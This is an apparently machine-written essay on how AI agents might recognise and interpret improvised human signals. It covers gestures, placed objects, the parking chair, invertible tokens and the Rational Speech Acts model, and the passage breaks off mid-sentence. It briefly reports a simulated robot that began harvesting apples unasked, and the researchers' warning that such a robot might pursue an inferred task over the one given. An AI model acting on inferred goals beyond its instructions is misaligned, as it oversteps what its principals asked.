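# How AI agents should interpret improvised human signals

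## What improvised signals are and how they carry meaning

An improvised signal is something a person does, places or writes to convey an intention, without a shared rule that fixes its meaning. Examples include a wave across a street, a coat on a seat and a scribbled "leave this alone for now". People read such signals all day with little effort. Driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents now encounter them too, but interpreting them is harder for machines because the meaning depends on more than the signal itself.

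The behavioural scientist Nick Chater gives a typical example in *How could we make a social robot?* (2023). A woman chatting in a crowded atrium at a conference sees a colleague arrive. She waves, points to her own name badge and gestures through the crowd towards the registration desk. The colleague smiles, points the same way and sets off. No fixed rule links pointing at a badge with a registration desk. The colleague works out the meaning from what both women know: conferences have registration desks where people collect badges, and the colleague has just arrived and cannot see the desk through the crowd.

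If the room were empty, the desk would be in plain view and both women would know it. Exactly the same hand movements could then hardly be an offer of help in finding the desk. Chater observes that they would more likely come across as a rather officious instruction to register at once.

### Natural signs, conventions and common ground

Smoke means fire and a red light means stop, but in different senses of "means". The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), gave a test for telling the two senses apart. If spots mean measles, nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradiction. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Smoke means fire in the same sense that spots mean measles. An improvised signal has the same kind of meaning as the bell, because the person who gives it may be wrong or lying without changing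 what it means.

On Grice's account, someone means something by an act if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The second condition excludes a man who drops someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene. He wants the detective to form a belief, but his plan depends on the detective not seeing that intention, so he has not told the detective anything. Grice also contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. The driver would stop for the first whatever she thought he intended, but the wave works only if she takes it as a request to stop. Grice adds that the effect must be within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond rather than simply causing the response. An addressee can therefore understand a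 signal and still decline to follow it.

A kitchen chair left in a parking space is both an obstacle and a signal. Any driver could move it in seconds, so it holds the space mostly because drivers recognise that somebody wants to keep it. Software that classes the chair only as a small object to avoid hitting misses that somebody is claiming the space.

The red light also depends on a convention. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the account that most philosophers still start from. It begins with coordination problems, in which each person does best by fitting their action to what they expect of the others, and more than one combination of actions would work. Driving is the standard example, since it matters little which side of the road people use as long as they all use the same one. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone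 conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller version, which adds that all this is common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that another regularity could have solved the same problem.

Signals fit Lewis's account of convention. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* illustrates this with the story of Paul Revere, in which a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well. The sexton and rider each get a payoff of 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they use different ones, so only their expectations of each other determine what two lanterns mean.

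The woman with the badge has no such history, so she relies on common ground, meaning what both sides know and know that the other knows. *Common ground*, a chapter by the psychologist Herbert Clark, describes it as in effect the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting and also believe that the other shares this expectation. Similarly, in the crowded atrium, if the colleague could not see the desk but the woman with the badge thought the colleague could, they might read the gesture differently.

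*Coordinating with each other in a material world* (Clark, 2005) sorts most signals that use objects, places and actions into "directing-to", typified by pointing, and "placing-for", as when a customer puts shampoo on a shop counter to show that he wants to buy it. The placing-for signal depends partly on the counter, because the same bottle on a shelf would convey nothing. It also depends on someone seeing the placement. Clark recalls that a clerk once didn't notice him put down his soap and shampoo, so he had to point and say "These two things over here."

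People often touch one thing to talk about another. In one of Clark's recordings, a woman furnishing a house on paper rubs a spot on the floor plan and asks whether "we need a plant here". By "here" she means a room in the imagined house. Similarly, the person touching the badge is referring to the place where one gets such a badge.

Clark also found that people often sustain a pointing or a placement, and that its start, continuation and end each mean something. A speaker who keeps her finger on the plan shows that she still wants her partner's attention there. Placed objects can remain after the reason for them has gone, which is seldom a problem with pointing. Someone may string tape across a door and go home, leaving the tape up for days after it is needed.

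### Degrees of formality

Few signals are purely conventional or purely improvised. The five below run from the most formal to the least.

| Signal | What people have settled beforehand | What the addressee must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Shape, colour, wording and legal effect | Almost nothing |
| Flagger's paddle (a hand-held STOP or SLOW sign at roadworks) | The wording, and the flagger's role | Which vehicles the flagger is addressing, and how far the instruction extends |
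| Police officer's own style of waving | The officer's role, and a core of familiar gestures | Which movement means "go", and to which driver |
| Chair in a parking space | A local custom in some streets, nothing in others | Whether someone put it there on purpose, why, and for how long |
| Single token on a box | Only that the token is a message | Whether it marks something to take or something to avoid |

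The traffic officer is in the middle of the table because police forces have tried to standardise the gestures. *Signals and Gestures for Directing Traffic* (1960) illustrated recommended gestures for American officers. Individual officers shorten and embellish these, so drivers have to recognise the standard gesture despite each officer's habits. The bottom row is a laboratory task in which one player marks a box for another, and the two must interpret the mark the same way without having discussed it.

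Philosophers have also come to see convention as a matter of degree. Lewis allowed for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cailin O'Connor goes further. She measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. Conventions can also be brief. Lewis describes two rowers who fall into a rhythm and keep to it for a few minutes because each expects the other to, and he counts this as a convention, if a peculiar one.

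Signals also move up the scale with use. *Semantic extension in a novel communication system* (Smith, Bowerman and Smith, 2025) describes the usual course. Someone uses a signal in a new way, and the addressee works out the meaning from the context. If the same use recurs often enough in similar contexts, the inference becomes routine, and the signal may eventually carry its new meaning without the context. The parking chair has gone through something like this in certain neighbourhoods, but a driver from elsewhere would not recognise it as a signal.

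Even one person can have a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals very often develop arbitrary patterns of behaviour that coordinate their past and future selves. For example, someone might put a red sticker on each folder she has yet to check, which works well for her. A software assistant that finds the stickers had no part in establishing this convention, and the stickers may not be messages to it.

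### The limits of a lookup table, and the case for rules

The most obvious design for a machine, a table that gives each signal one meaning, *m* = *f*(*s*), fails because the same form can have different meanings, as the badge gesture does in two rooms. Adding the situation as a second input, *m* = *f*(*s*, *c*), is right in principle, but nobody can list everything that belongs in *c*. Chater points out that if the woman had just changed universities, her colleague might think she was pointing at the new affiliation printed on the badge, and that this would depend on whether the colleague could read it from where she stood. Twenty yes-or-no facts of that sort would give 2²⁰ rows, about a million, for a single gesture, and the next conference would add another fact to the list.

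A table also has no row for a signal that someone has just invented. Chater notes that people can handle such signals even when they seem to have no earlier example to draw on. This, along with the lack of any large dataset of wordless exchanges, made him doubt that systems like GPT-3 could learn the skill. His conclusion is less secure than his observation about people, because a trained model, unlike a table, can respond sensibly to inputs that match nothing in its training data. Finding out how well a given model reads new signals therefore requires testing it.

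Simulations have repeatedly shown that artificial agents that develop their own codes can learn a fixed mapping from signals to objects. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) reviews these simulations and argues that treating meaning as a mapping has held the field back, because people use signals to influence what others do, and they adjust to one another over time.

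Rules still have advantages. A pedestrian can predict what a car will do at a red light without knowing how the car interprets people. An engineer can check each rule on a list. A stranger with a plausible story might persuade an agent that weighs intentions, but not one that follows a fixed rule. These are strong reasons to keep signals at the top of the scale formal, and to formalize those lower down where people will accept it.

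But writing a rule down does not by itself bring those benefits. *Seven Sensible Signals*, a list for American motorists, tells a driver who wants to pass a slower vehicle in the left lane to blink the left indicator four to six times and, if nothing happens, to flash the headlights briefly. A police officer in the Los Angeles Times' *Proceed With Caution if Using Highway Hand Signals* advised caution with the same flash because "it can be misinterpreted". The driver in front may never have seen the list, so what Lewis calls the expectation of conformity is missing. A car programmed with the list would be following a rule that the people around it were not.

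A sensible design uses both, roughly as Grice describes. We presume that people mean what others normally mean by a signal, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. If we are still in doubt, we look at the context and at any obvious purpose the person has. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. The table then supplies a starting point that the situation can overturn. The evidence needed to overturn it depends on the signal's place on the scale, and should be very strong for a stop sign and much less so for a thumbs-up.

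### Four judgements

Suppose a driverless car looking for somewhere to stop comes upon the kitchen chair. It has four things to judge.

1. **Is this a signal, and for whom?** Someone may have put the chair there for drivers to see, or may have set it down while unloading a van. If it is a signal, the person probably had human drivers in mind, and the question is whether the message extends to any vehicle that wants the space.
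2. **What does it mean?** "I'm coming back, keep this free" is the likeliest reading on a residential street. Beside a fresh patch of concrete, "don't drive on this" is likelier.
3. **Does the signaller have authority?** Authority here is the right to direct this agent in this matter. A resident may have no legal claim on a public kerb, while a removal firm may hold a permit for that very stretch.
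4. **What should the car do?** It could comply, wait or ask. If there is another space twenty metres on, leaving the chair alone costs next to nothing, and the car may do so even if it concludes that the resident has no right to the spot.

The second judgement does not depend on the third. Chater imagines archenemies playing the game with the boxes. Each can see that the token means "the prize is here", and each may suspect a trick. They understand the signal by asking what it would mean if they were cooperating, which does not require them to trust each other. An agent that merges the two judgements will tend either to follow anyone whose wave it can interpret, or to dismiss a clear message from someone without authority as noise and miss what could be a useful warning.

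A reading is correct if it matches what the signaller intended. Grice counts only the primary intention, so a resident who hopes that the chair will also annoy her neighbour does not mean that by it, and the car need not guess at it. The match cannot be perfect, since Smith and colleagues stress that an addressee uses the signal as evidence and can reconstruct the message only approximately.

Under this standard, whether a reading is correct also doesn't depend on how things turn out. In a variation on the badge scene, Chater supposes that the woman was signalling to somebody standing behind her colleague. The colleague smiles back, sets off and finds the desk, which was what she needed, but she has still misread the signal. A correct reading can also be unsafe to act on. Suppose a driver waves a robotaxi across a junction without noticing a cyclist coming up on the inside. The wave does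 mean "go ahead", but the robotaxi should stay where it is because of the cyclist.

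## Noticing that something is meant as a signal, and for whom

An agent must recognise that something is meant as a signal before it can interpret it. Four cones in a line across a lane are almost certainly there on purpose, but a single cone on its side may have slid off a truck. With gestures, it can also be unclear whom the signal is for. A man waving at the kerb may be waving at a self-driving car, at the taxi behind it or at a friend across the road.

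Most experiments on how people invent signals don't test whether participants can recognise that something is a signal and whom it is for. The experimenters give participants a channel for messages, so anything that arrives through it is obviously a message, or they decide beforehand who will send and who will receive. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) describes a game with no dedicated message channel and no assigned roles.

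### The embodied communication game

Scott-Phillips describes an everyday version of the problem in The Psychologist. When he tilts his coffee cup to ask for more, something about the tilt has to show that he is asking, since people also tilt cups to drink.

In the game, two people who never meet play over networked computers. Each controls a stick man in a box of four squares, and the computer colours every square red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players see both boxes and all the movements, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They press the space bar to finish a round, and score a point if both have stopped on the same colour. At least one colour always appears in both boxes, so a point is always possible. The stick men jump from the centre of one square to the centre of another, so players can't trace letters. A pair's final score is its longest run of consecutive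 points over about 40 minutes, so lucky guesses don't help much.

The players could communicate only by moving, and they also had to move to reach a square. All of them were fluent in a human language, yet 5 of the 12 pairs never communicated successfully. Those five pairs' longest runs were between 3 and 7 points, compared with 14 to 83 for the seven pairs that succeeded.

Five of those seven pairs succeeded in much the same way. They first got into the habit of going to one default colour, often red, whenever they had it. This gave each player a firm expectation of what the other would do, though it wasn't yet communication. Eventually one player had no red square and, instead of walking straight to another colour, ran back and forth along one side of the box or looped around it to mean roughly "no red". The partner couldn't tell which colour to choose, but realised that the odd movement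 was deliberate and tried something other than red. After several such rounds the pair settled on a second colour, and the movement came to mean that colour. Signals for the other two colours then came easily. In the other two successful pairs, one player made up a whole code alone and kept using it until the partner understood it.

In a second run with 12 new pairs, the researchers made the habit useless by ensuring that the colour on which a pair had just scored was never available to both players in the next round. Any of the earlier codes would still have worked, but only two pairs developed one.

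Across both runs, the researchers judged that someone in 17 of the 24 pairs had tried to show that a movement was a signal, usually by repeating it without a break in two successive rounds. The partner noticed in all six pairs with a default colour, but in only 3 of the 11 without one. Pairs settled on a default colour themselves, so some of that gap may reflect better players. But the second run, in which the experimenters controlled the rule, points the same way.

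A loop around the box stood out because the partner expected a straight walk to red. Similarly, a self-driving car must be able to predict well how pedestrians move when they aren't signalling before it can detect that one is.

### Cues from a person who is present

Psychologists use the term ostensive cue for behaviour that reveals an intention to communicate. According to *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants*, such cues show both that someone means to communicate and who the addressee is.

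Eye contact shows both that something is meant as a signal and whom it is for, and even newborns prefer faces that look straight at them. But researchers disagree about whether eye contact has a special status. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after the adult had looked them in the eye, and also after the adult had shivered while looking down, but not after the adult had simply looked down. So eye contact may help infants partly because it gets their attention. It can also be misleading in traffic, where pedestrians often look at a driver only to check that the car is slowing.

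Exaggeration works because people usually move efficiently when they want to get something done. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, put this as a formula:

*P*(*W* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*W*) × Σᵢ *P*(*a* | *gᵢ*) *P*(*gᵢ* | *W*)

Here *W* is the hypothesis that the person is acting on the physical world, *a* is the movement, and each *gᵢ* is a practical goal such as reaching a door. If no practical goal makes the movement likely, the sum is small and communication becomes the better explanation. The researchers showed people a moving dot representing a walker and asked them to rate whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.77. People were also more likely to see a message in paths that looked pointless from the start than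 in paths that looked purposeful at first.

This cue fails when something the observer can't see explains the movement. When the researchers added barriers that gave the walker a reason for the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. A man who swings wide on the pavement may be avoiding a puddle that the car's cameras don't show. A detector that flags everything unusual would also not match human judgement. In a separate test with videos of hand movements, ratings of how weird each one looked did not follow the same pattern as ratings of how communicative it looked.

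Repeating a movement also makes a practical purpose less likely, because one wipe is normally enough to clean a hand, and repeated wipes in the air don't clean anything. Scratching is an exception, because people repeat it to relieve an itch. Some people exploit such exceptions, for instance by rubbing an eye with the middle finger so that they can deny that they meant an insult. Royka and colleagues also told participants that the communicative movements were established gestures, though unfamiliar ones, so it is less certain that their results apply to gestures that someone has just made up.

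People who want a response tend to wait for it. Warren and Call (2022), in *Inferential Communication*, describe the usual marks of intentional communication in research on infants and other primates. The signaller checks that the other is attending, looks back and forth between the other and the object of interest, persists if nothing happens, and then tries a different signal. These marks are not conclusive, and coral reef fish show several of them. Someone struggling with a jammed ticket machine also persists and tries variations. A tired flagger, however, may flick a hand once and look away even though the gesture is deliberate.

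### Objects whose maker has left

A person who has left can't make eye contact or repeat a gesture, but sometimes the arrangement they left behind could only have been produced by a person's effort. In *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, Lopez-Brau (2023) showed 160 people pictures of blocks lying in a box with a hole in the top, and asked how likely it was that a person had moved them. A stack of blocks far from the hole, for example, made people suspect that somebody had been there. A computer model dropped simulated blocks through the hole 10,000 times and measured how closely the results resembled each picture. Its estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.86.

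Effort can show that a person was involved without showing that they meant to communicate. For example, people leave gloves by the front door for convenience. Lopez-Brau also mentions a ball, a dropped wallet and an empty paper bag, none of which would seem like a message in front of a door. An object's position helps somewhat in recognizing a signal. When participants compared two doors, one with an object in the doorway and the other with the same object beside it, 72.5% chose the blocked door as the one where somebody was trying to tell them something.

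Order is not always a good clue that a person arranged something. In a review, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people stop inferring that someone made a neat arrangement if gravity could have produced it. Small flaws can even make an arrangement look more like a person's work. In one of Lopez-Brau's experiments, people found a slightly crooked tower of blocks among straight ones faster than a straight one among crooked ones. An uneven row of cones may look more like a road crew's work than a perfect row does.

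Suppose a car finds a kitchen chair standing upright in a residential street, with nobody nearby. The chair may have fallen from a vehicle, or someone may have set it down while unloading a van or put it there as a message. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance it would be upright | Probability once the car sees it is upright | Chance nobody would be nearby | Probability after both observations |
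|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fell from a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Someone set it down in passing | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Someone placed it as a message | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The car updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying it by the chance of the new observation under that explanation, then dividing by the sum of these products for all three explanations. The chair is 19 times more likely to be upright if a person put it down than if it fell, so its position almost rules out a fall. The position doesn't help distinguish a message from a pause in unloading, because the chair would be upright in either case. The absence of a van and its driver is the main evidence against a pause in unloading.

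The starting probabilities matter as much as the observations. On a motorway, where nearly every chair has fallen off a vehicle, they might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The same two observations would then leave an 84% chance of a fall and a 14% chance of a message. Cones would need different figures because they have heavy bases and are more likely than a chair to land upright. A single standing cone is therefore weaker evidence of a message, but several at even intervals are much stronger evidence.

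### What the present state shows about people's wishes

The chair example compares three possible pasts, whereas in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider every past that could have led to the present and ask what the person must have wanted in each. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking about the room. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care. The carpet would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it, so the robot can infer very little from it about that preference.

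The formula is

*P*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *θ*)

where *s*₀ is the state the robot finds, *θ* is a set of weights describing what Alice values, and the sum covers every history *τ* of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. The robot looks for the *θ* that makes the present state most probable. It then adds these inferred values to the task it was given and plans a route that serves both. In the simulated room, it reached the purple door without breaking the vase.

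The vase is evidence of Alice's wishes, but she never meant it as a signal, so it is closer to Grice's smoke than to his bus bell. The method is therefore useful when an agent can't tell whether an object is a signal. Someone who has arranged tools on a bench probably wants them to stay that way, whether or not they meant the arrangement as a message.

The method makes strong assumptions. The robot must know how its world works, because otherwise it can't tell what people caused from what would have happened anyway. The designers hand-pick the features Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases. The robot also treats her as roughly rational and needs an estimate of how long she has been acting. If it assumes she has taken only one or two steps, almost any set of values could explain them.

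In one of the failures, the robot knew where Alice had started and walked straight through the vase. The vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and so it learned to avoid the vase.

Old tape across a door poses the opposite problem. People may have left it there for days because nobody could be bothered to take it down. If the model doesn't account for the effort of removing the tape, it may infer from this that people want it there.

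### Missing a signal and seeing one that isn't there

Some driverless cars have failed to recognise work zones, which is a miss. A false alarm would be stopping in traffic because a pedestrian waved to a friend. Making a detector more sensitive reduces the first error and increases the second. If *p* is the probability that something is a signal, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the agent should treat it as a signal when

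*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a signal is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an agent should treat something as a signal once the probability that it is one reaches 10%, and even the chair on the motorway meets that threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, which is too high for the chair to meet.

When real signals are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one arm movement in 200 near a road is a signal to the car, and that a detector catches 95% of these but reacts to 5% of the rest. Fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real.

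People make this error too. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a view that people are innately too ready to attribute things to agents. People can also infer a message from familiar objects when the objects' position doesn't support it. Lopez-Brau put traffic cones, construction tape and barrier posts beside doorways without blocking them, and asked participants what somebody was trying to say. In 93% of cases, participants answered that they should stay out. The wording of the question implied that there was a message, which may have inflated the figure. Still, a model that has learned to associate cones with closures could make the same mistake with cones stacked for collection.

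People take into account whether a movement was deliberate. Across the six experiments in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, listeners inferred the meanings of new words partly from a speaker's gestures, but only when the gestures were part of an intentional act of communication.

Shah and colleagues' method can also produce false alarms. In another simulation, the robot found apples in a basket near some trees and began harvesting more without being asked. The experimenters wanted that result, but they warn that such a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one Alice has given it.

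### Who the addressee is

People can infer an addressee they can't see. Royka and colleagues showed viewers a woman making odd, repeated hand movements and asked whether anyone else was in the room. Viewers inferred a second person in 95% of trials in the United States and 79% of trials among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. When she made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands, most judged that she was alone. A self-driving car can use the same reasoning. If a woman beckons from an otherwise empty pavement, she is addressing either the car or someone it can't see, perhaps a child behind a parked van.

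People can often easily tell whom a message is for. *InCHORRRuS*, a review of how adults communicate with infants, lists looking at infants, saying their names and touching them as ways to show that a message is for them. These methods are little help to a passer-by signalling to a driverless car, which has no eyes to look into and usually no name the passer-by would know.

Timing can still help. *A World Unto Itself* lists it with eye contact among the cues that show someone is communicating with you in particular. If a person starts waving as the car approaches and changes the wave when the car slows, they are probably responding to the car. A machine without a face may also be able to show that it is attending just by responding promptly. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* describes research in which infants of eight months and older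 followed the turns of an unfamiliar agent once it had reacted to their behaviour.

If an AI agent doesn't respond to a signal, people may take offence. Chater compares starting to communicate with making a social advance, which the other person can accept or pointedly ignore. A pedestrian who waves at a self-driving car and gets no reaction can't tell whether the car missed the wave, failed to understand it or ignored it.

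Many signallers expect a human to receive their message, but a machine receives it instead. Usually they are addressing whoever fills a certain role. Someone who puts out cones is addressing anyone driving in that lane, and a programmer who writes "don't merge this until I'm back" is addressing anyone about to merge the code. An automated driver or a software agent in that role is an addressee, even if the signaller never thought of it. A reasonable test is whether the signaller, on learning that a machine was there, would still want it to act on the message. The person who put out the cones plainly would. A note that reads "Sam, ring me before you touch this" is meant for Sam, so the agent needn't ring anybody, but the writer would hardly want it to change the file.

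A signal may be useful to an agent even when it's meant for someone else. A woman who puts red stickers on folders she hasn't checked is reminding only herself, but an assistant that finds them can learn that those folders aren't finished. When a man beckons to a friend across the road, a self-driving car should expect the friend to step off the kerb, even though the gesture isn't meant for the car.

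## Working out what the signal means

An agent may know that somebody put a single token on a box as a message and still not know whether to open the box or leave it alone. It needs pragmatic inference, which means working out what someone means from the signal, the situation and the person's likely aims. Removal crews do this routinely. A strip of tape on one wardrobe probably means "leave this" if the family is taking nearly everything to the new house, but "take this" if they are leaving nearly everything behind.

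Tape like this is an invertible signal, which keeps the same form but reverses its meaning when the situation changes. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) studied how people produce and read such signals in a computer game that gave them very little other information.

### Three boxes, bananas and scorpions

Two players see the same three boxes from opposite sides. Each box contains either a banana, which both players want, or a scorpion, which both want to avoid. Only the sender can see into the boxes, and only the receiver can open them. The sender can communicate only by putting white tokens on boxes. The receiver then puts an axe on each box he wants to open.

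Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which box holds which. Normally both players can see the shadows, and each can tell that the other sees them. On some trials a wall hides the shadows from the receiver. The sender still knows how many bananas there are, but this is no longer common ground. Misyak and colleagues also varied the numbers of tokens, bananas and axes independently, using one or two of each. With the wall present or absent, this made 16 kinds of trial.

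In Experiment 1, 22 students played 64 trials each. The software gave them a new anonymous partner for each trial, so no pair could develop a private code. After each trial, both players saw what was in the opened boxes. When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95% of the time. With two bananas, two tokens and two axes, they marked both bananas on 98% of trials. These two results alone would fit a fixed rule that a token means a banana.

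Senders usually broke the rule when they had two bananas to point out but only one token. On these "inversion" trials, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time. The receiver could see from the shadows that there was only one scorpion, so he could open the other two boxes and collect both bananas.

Senders were much less likely to mark the scorpion after either of two small changes, although the boxes still held two bananas and a scorpion. When the receiver had only one axe, and so could collect only one banana, senders marked the scorpion on 32% of trials. When the wall hid the shadows, they marked the scorpion on 48% of trials and a banana on 50%.

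The players didn't need practice to invert the signal. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice on the first inversion trial, and most receivers read the mark correctly. Neither rate differed significantly on later trials.

Experiment 2 removed the live partner and the feedback. Sixteen people produced signals, and another 16 interpreted them on a different day. Senders marked the scorpion on 56% of inversion trials, 23% of wall trials and 38% of one-axe trials. On inversion trials, receivers read the token as marking the scorpion 45% of the time and a banana 33% of the time. On the other 22%, they did something else, such as opening only one of the unmarked boxes. They did not use the scorpion reading significantly more often on inversion trials than on one-axe trials.

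These figures allow a rough estimate of how often strangers would understand each other. If senders and receivers meet at random, both will treat the token as marking the scorpion about 25% of the time (0.56 × 0.45) and as marking a banana about 14% of the time (0.42 × 0.33), so they would agree in only about two cases out of five. People can invert a signal without any feedback, but they can't count on a stranger to understand it. An agent interpreting a one-off signal from a stranger is in much the same position as these receivers.

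Ordinary language has invertible signals too. Misyak and colleagues point out that dusting a cake means adding powder and dusting a trophy means removing it, and that people say "that's just what we need" about both good news and setbacks. An earlier summary of the work, *Invertible signals* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2015), argued that such signals are a problem for theories in which people learn what a signal means from what usually accompanies it. A player who had only counted how often tokens and bananas went together would open the marked box on an inversion trial and find a scorpion. A learner that also tracked the number of tokens and axes could eventually pick up the pattern, but this would not explain why people got it right the first time.

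### Calculating which convention pays

Players seem to choose the convention that would earn the pair the most points in their situation. The example below compares two conventions, "the token marks a scorpion" and "the token marks a banana". It assumes that a banana adds 1 point and a scorpion subtracts 2. Its other settings are also assumptions.

On an inversion trial, marking the scorpion lets the receiver open the other two boxes and earn 2 points. Marking a banana earns 1 point, because the other two boxes hold one banana and one scorpion, and opening one of them at random loses half a point on average. With only one axe, both conventions earn 1 point.

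Behind the wall, the receiver doesn't know whether there are one or two bananas, which are equally likely. If the token marks a scorpion and he opens the other two boxes, he earns 2 when there are two bananas. When there is only one, he finds the banana and a second scorpion, for a net loss of 1, so his average is 0.5. If the token marks a banana, he opens that box and earns 1 either way.

People don't always pick the best option, and marking a banana probably comes to mind more easily. The calculation allows for both by giving each convention *k* a probability

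*P*(*k*) ∝ prior(*k*) × exp(2 × payoff(*k*))

with a prior of 0.2 for marking the scorpion and 0.8 for marking a banana. On inversion trials the two weights are 0.2 × *e*⁴, or about 10.9, and 0.8 × *e*², or about 5.9. Marking the scorpion therefore gets 10.9 / 16.8, or 65%.

| Trial | Payoff if the token marks a scorpion | Payoff if it marks a banana | Calculated rate of marking the scorpion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
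|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 2 | 1 | 65% | 91% | 56% |
| One axe | 1 | 1 | 20% | 32% | 38% |
| Wall | 0.5 | 1 | 8% | 48% | 23% |

The calculation correctly predicts that marking the scorpion is the most likely choice only on inversion trials. It also puts the three rates in the same order as Experiment 2. But the rate it predicts for the wall trials in Experiment 1 is far too low.

Changing the calculation's settings doesn't solve the problem. The payoffs tie on one-axe trials, so the rate on those trials can serve as the prior. Changing the multiplier from 2 can then make the calculation fit the inversion trials exactly, which leaves the wall trials as a test. On the wall trials, the adjusted calculation gives 30% for Experiment 2, reasonably close to the 23% that senders produced. For Experiment 1 it gives 9%, but senders produced 48%.

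One likely reason is that senders sometimes forgot what the receiver couldn't see. Apart from the wall, a wall trial looks to the sender like an inversion trial. If senders overlooked the wall on slightly under half of wall trials, and on those trials behaved as they did on inversion trials, the overall rate would be about 48%. Misyak and colleagues had anticipated some difficulty, because earlier studies suggested that people find it hard to separate what only they know from what both people know when the difference is due to a temporary barrier.

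Players in Experiment 1 may also have been following habit, carrying the scorpion convention over to trials with a wall after watching it succeed on inversion trials. Players in Experiment 2 never saw a result, which could explain why the calculation does better there. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show whether habit is the reason.

Misyak and colleagues emphasise the drop from 91% to 48%. Senders who relied only on their own knowledge would have marked the scorpion just as often with the wall as without it, so many of them must have taken the receiver's view into account. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't explain the 48% of signals that still marked the scorpion. When there was only one banana, senders nearly always marked it, so overall a token behind the wall marked a banana roughly three times in four. Opening the marked box was still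 the receiver's best choice, but it would earn 0.25 on average, compared with 1 if senders always marked bananas.

An agent should allow for signallers forgetting what the agent doesn't know. While a robot is away, a site manager might explain that one of two doors is broken. If he later points at one of the doors, forgetting that the robot missed the explanation, the robot can't tell whether he means the door to use or the door to avoid.

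### Rational Speech Acts and the missing literal meaning

The calculation above was given two conventions to choose between. The best-known mathematical theory of pragmatic inference, Rational Speech Acts (RSA), starts instead from what words literally mean and has speaker and listener reason about each other. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, set it out in three steps, which take this form when the speaker knows the facts:

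1. A literal listener rules out whatever would make the signal false: *L*₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ℒ(*u*, *w*) × *P*(*w*).
2. A speaker chooses a signal that would lead this listener to the truth without costing too much effort: *S*₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(*λ*[log *L*₀(*w* | *u*) − *c*(*u*)]).
3. A pragmatic listener works out what would have made the speaker choose that signal: *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × *S*₁(*u* | *w*).

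Here *u* is the signal, *w* is a possible state of the world and *P*(*w*) is how likely that state was beforehand. The lexicon ℒ(*u*, *w*) is 1 if the signal is literally true in that state and 0 if it isn't. The effort needed to produce the signal is *c*(*u*), and a higher *λ* means the speaker picks the best signal more reliably.

Suppose there are two green objects on a table, a ball and an odd shape that is hard to describe. A woman says she is thinking of the green one. A literal listener would give each object a probability of ½. But if she had meant the ball, she could have said "ball". With *λ* = 1 and equal costs, a speaker who means the ball says "ball" two-thirds of the time and "green" one-third of the time, while a speaker who means the odd object can only say "green". The pragmatic listener compares ⅓ with 1 and gives the odd object a probability of ¾.

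This works because "ball" and "green" already have meanings, which a token on a box lacks. If every placement of the token is literally compatible with every arrangement of the boxes, the literal listener learns nothing from it. The speaker then has no reason to prefer one placement over another, so the pragmatic listener learns nothing either. More rounds of reasoning don't help, since Bergen and colleagues prove that if two signals have the same literal meaning, listeners at every level interpret them identically. The speaker's probabilities for the two signals can differ only by a constant factor that reflects their costs, and this factor cancels out when the listener interprets them.

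The RSA theory fails if the token has no literal meaning, and it fails in a different way if we give the token a fixed one, such as "there is a banana in this box". Marking the scorpion would then be false, so an RSA speaker would never do it. On inversion trials the model would keep marking bananas, while people marked the scorpion 91% of the time.

Bergen and colleagues offer a repair in which the listener is uncertain about the lexicon itself. She considers several possible lexicons, works out what a speaker would do under each, and averages:

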